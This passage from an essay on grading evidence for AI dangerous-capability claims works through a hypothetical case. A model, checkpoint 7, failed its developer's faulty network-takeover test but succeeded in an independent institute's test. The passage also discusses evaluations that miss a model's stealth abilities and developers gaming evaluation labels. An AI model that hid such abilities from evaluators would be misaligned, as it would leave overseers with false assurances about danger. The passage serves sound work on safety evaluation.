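| | Self-rerun | Outside firm's run | Institute's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier | Self-rerun | Second-environment rerun | Independent confirmation |
| Validity | Poor | Poor | Good for small, undefended networks |
| Elicitation | Weak | Weak | Strong enough to reveal the ability |
| Demonstrated competence | None on record | None on record | Has found similar abilities in other models |

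Before the institute's test, nobody knew about the faults, so the assessor would have had to enter "unchecked" for the validity of both reruns. That entry would have been a useful warning, because thirty attempts had failed and nobody had shown that any model could pass the test.

A short written reason for each of these judgments is probably more useful than a numerical probability. Barrett and colleagues considered assigning probabilities when they weighed DeepMind's evidence, but chose verbal categories such as "moderate" and "weak" confirmation, because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. The two reviewers who did the work found the exercise valuable but the results not directly useful.

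**Step 7: the wording.** *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) pairs levels of evidence for scientific claims with "licensed wording". At the lowest level, researchers may say that an AI proposed a possible mechanism or candidate. Only at a much higher level may they say that a finding can support a drug, a material or an engineering use. Safety claims could have a similar ladder:

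| Evidence | Strongest wording it supports |
|---|---|
| A result that no outsider can review | "The company reports that the model failed its test" |
| A self-rerun of a valid test | "The model failed this test repeatedly under these conditions" |
| A second-environment rerun of a valid test | "The model failed this test in more than one set-up" |
| Independent confirmation, with strong elicitation by competent testers | "Tests by different methods found no sign that the model exceeds the threshold, up to this budget" |
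| A valid success in any test | "The model can do this under these conditions" |

If a test's validity is poor or unchecked, assessors may describe what happened but may not draw conclusions about the model's ability. No row supports saying that a model "cannot" do something. OpenAI likewise recommends that when a model is still improving with a larger budget, evaluators describe the score as performance under that harness and budget, not as the upper limit of the model's ability.

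Before the institute's test, the assessor could have approved this wording: "Checkpoint 7 failed Larkfield's network test in all 30 attempts, with 10 million tokens each. Every attempt used Larkfield's tasks and harness, and nobody has shown that the test can be passed." Readers would have seen how little evidence Larkfield had. The procedure would have stopped Larkfield from claiming that the model was below the threshold, even though nobody yet knew that the claim was false.

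After the institute's test, the wording becomes: "With its safeguards off, checkpoint 7 took over a small, undefended network in four of ten attempts, with 50 million tokens each. It exceeds Larkfield's threshold." The evidence does not support any statement about defended networks or the released product with its safeguards on.

In Barrett and colleagues' review, the wording of a claim affected how well the evidence supported it. They judged that DeepMind's tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not robustly show the stealth of the most skilled humans *on those tests*. They found only weak support for the claim that the model lacks such stealth in actual use, which is the claim DeepMind's argument depended on.

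**Step 8: what would void the grade.** Medical evidence can become outdated even if no one made a mistake. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) describes trials from 2020 and 2021 which showed that certain antibodies reduced deaths from Covid-19. The World Health Organization recommended the antibodies. Then the virus changed, and laboratory tests showed that they neutralized the new variants much less well. The trials were as sound as before, but they had become "very indirect" evidence about current patients, and the organization's experts strongly recommended against the treatment.

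AI models change faster than viruses. Barrett and colleagues also note that DeepMind's argument relies on models lacking some abilities that developers are actively trying to build, such as a model's awareness of its situation. They recommend that a developer explain what observed behavior would invalidate its argument.

If Larkfield repaired its test and an independent test also found no danger, the assessor could state that any of the following would void the grade:

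- Larkfield trains the model further or gives it a new tool.
- Somebody publishes a harness that clearly improves the model's performance on similar tasks.
- Prices fall so far that attackers can afford much more than 50 million tokens per attempt.
- Somebody finds a fault in an element that both tests shared.

A finding of danger should not lapse so easily. If Larkfield trains checkpoint 8, the institute's successes with checkpoint 7 are no longer direct evidence about the current model, but Larkfield should still have to show that checkpoint 8 lacks the ability before it stops treating the model as dangerous.

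### Why one success outweighs many failures

The institute's four successes outweigh the 30 failures as evidence of whether the model can take over such a network. Even one success would have refuted a claim that it cannot, because a genuine takeover requires the ability, while a failure can have many causes.

Suppose a model's failures on a test have already made a reader 93% confident that the model is safe. If the test has a fault that persists across runs, further failures will add almost nothing to that confidence.

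Now suppose that an independent test catches 80% of dangerous models, and that 2% of safe models appear to succeed by using some shortcut. A success is then 40 times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one, so seeing one lowers the reader's confidence that the model is safe from 93% to 25%.

This depends on the success being valid. If nobody reads the transcripts and 20% of safe models therefore seem to succeed, the factor is only 4 and the reader remains 77% confident that the model is safe. METR's corrected estimate for GPT-5.4 shows that this worry is realistic. Before an assessor lets one success overturn a claim, somebody other than the original tester should read the transcript, rule out leaked answers, confirm the checkpoint, and check that the test conditions match the claim. For example, the Astra models' successes in AISI's test show what they could do from a foothold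 inside the network, not from outside it.

Repeated failures to find a harm can be strong evidence that the risk is low, under the right conditions. None of the 2,821 passengers in the compression-stocking trials had a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung), which puts the risk below about 0.11% at the 95% confidence level. Schünemann and colleagues say reviewers could rate the certainty of this result as high, provided the trials checked for clots properly.

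Larkfield's 30 failures are much weaker evidence, both because there are fewer of them and because every attempt used the same network and harness, whereas the passengers were different people. To build comparable evidence, evaluators would need many different networks, several good harnesses, and a check that the tests can detect the ability in a model that has it.

### Objections to grading

A good internal test is often better than a poor independent one, so assessors should judge quality separately from the tier. They can record "self-rerun, strong elicitation" next to "independent test, weak elicitation" and explain which deserves more weight.

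Most of the evidence for the quality of an internal test also comes from the developer, so an assessor who can't read the logs or inspect the harness has to enter "unchecked". Better access helps with both problems. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) argues that better access makes outside tests more rigorous, and that evaluators need continued access to the same version of a model, even after the company has replaced it, to replicate results independently. Results are easier to grade when the model succeeds. If Larkfield's own staff find that the model can take over a network, the assessor can usually accept this at once, because Larkfield has little reason to exaggerate it.

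Release schedules are a more practical obstacle. Barrett and colleagues' review took six people about a day a week each for three months, or roughly four person-months, and covered only one round of comments on a published argument. No company will delay every release by three months so that assessors can finish eight steps.

Under this procedure, a company can release a model before assessors finish, provided it claims no more than the evidence supports on that day. It can release with a self-rerun and say so, and the assessor can revise the grade as results come in. Assessors can also do much of the work in advance. AISI, for example, had already built its Zero Energy network when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra. An assessor could restate the claim and list the likely shared elements while the developer is still training the model, then repeat the important tests on the final checkpoint.

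This reply is weaker when a company publishes a model's files for anyone to download, because the company can't withdraw them if a later test reveals a danger. It then has good reason to wait for independent confirmation of the most important claims before publishing.

A test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon may contain material that nobody should publish. The AAIMES Network recommends different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developer, which may need to know exactly how an attack worked. Bucknall and colleagues say that evaluators also have to keep their questions secret from developers to prevent contamination.

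But secrecy hinders reruns more than independent confirmation. An outsider needs Larkfield's tasks to rerun its test, but needs only the claim, the threshold and access to the model to test the claim. Two bodies could each keep a dangerous test secret and still compare their conclusions. Someone would have to check that the secret tests were valid, which a confidential panel could do. Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that a panel of five to seven people would spend a total of 40 to 60 hours on each paper.

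If a company can't show its evidence to anyone, its safety claim has to be worded more weakly. This can be unfair to a company whose secret test was excellent, but the public can't tell an excellent secret test from a bad one. The company can still use the result for its own decisions.

Companies will also aim for the label "independent confirmation", much as Bucknall and colleagues worry that developers may build models to satisfy a published metric. To get it, a company could hire a firm that is bad at elicitation, or narrow its claim until almost any model would satisfy it. For example, Larkfield could claim only that its model fails with 10 million tokens, and an honest outsider might confirm that.

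Several parts of the procedure make it harder for a company to mislead people with a grade. The assessor derives the claim from the decision it is meant to justify, so a company can't use a narrow claim to support a broad release. Anyone who quotes the tier also has to quote the three quality judgments. A second assessor can regrade a random sample of claims without seeing the first grades. These measures won't stop a determined company with a friendly assessor, so the procedure also depends on the assessor being free to publish an unwelcome grade.

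Full independence for every claim is impractical because a system card may contain dozens of claims, and there are too few evaluators to build a new network for each one. Vishwarupe and colleagues reserve their full panel for the most hazardous subjects and let a single expert review the rest. Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest higher minimum scores for higher-risk systems, though they call these minimums provisional.

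Independent confirmation is most worthwhile for the few claims that a release depends on and that could lead to serious harm if they are false. Assessors should choose these claims by how bad the harm would be, not by how safe the model looked in the developer's own test. Other claims can stay at the level of a self-rerun, as long as their wording reflects that. Assessors could pick a few of these at random for independent tests, so that the developer can't predict which ones will get a closer look.

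A partially independent test also takes less work than a completely new one. At Larkfield, a new harness alone would have cast doubt on the original result.
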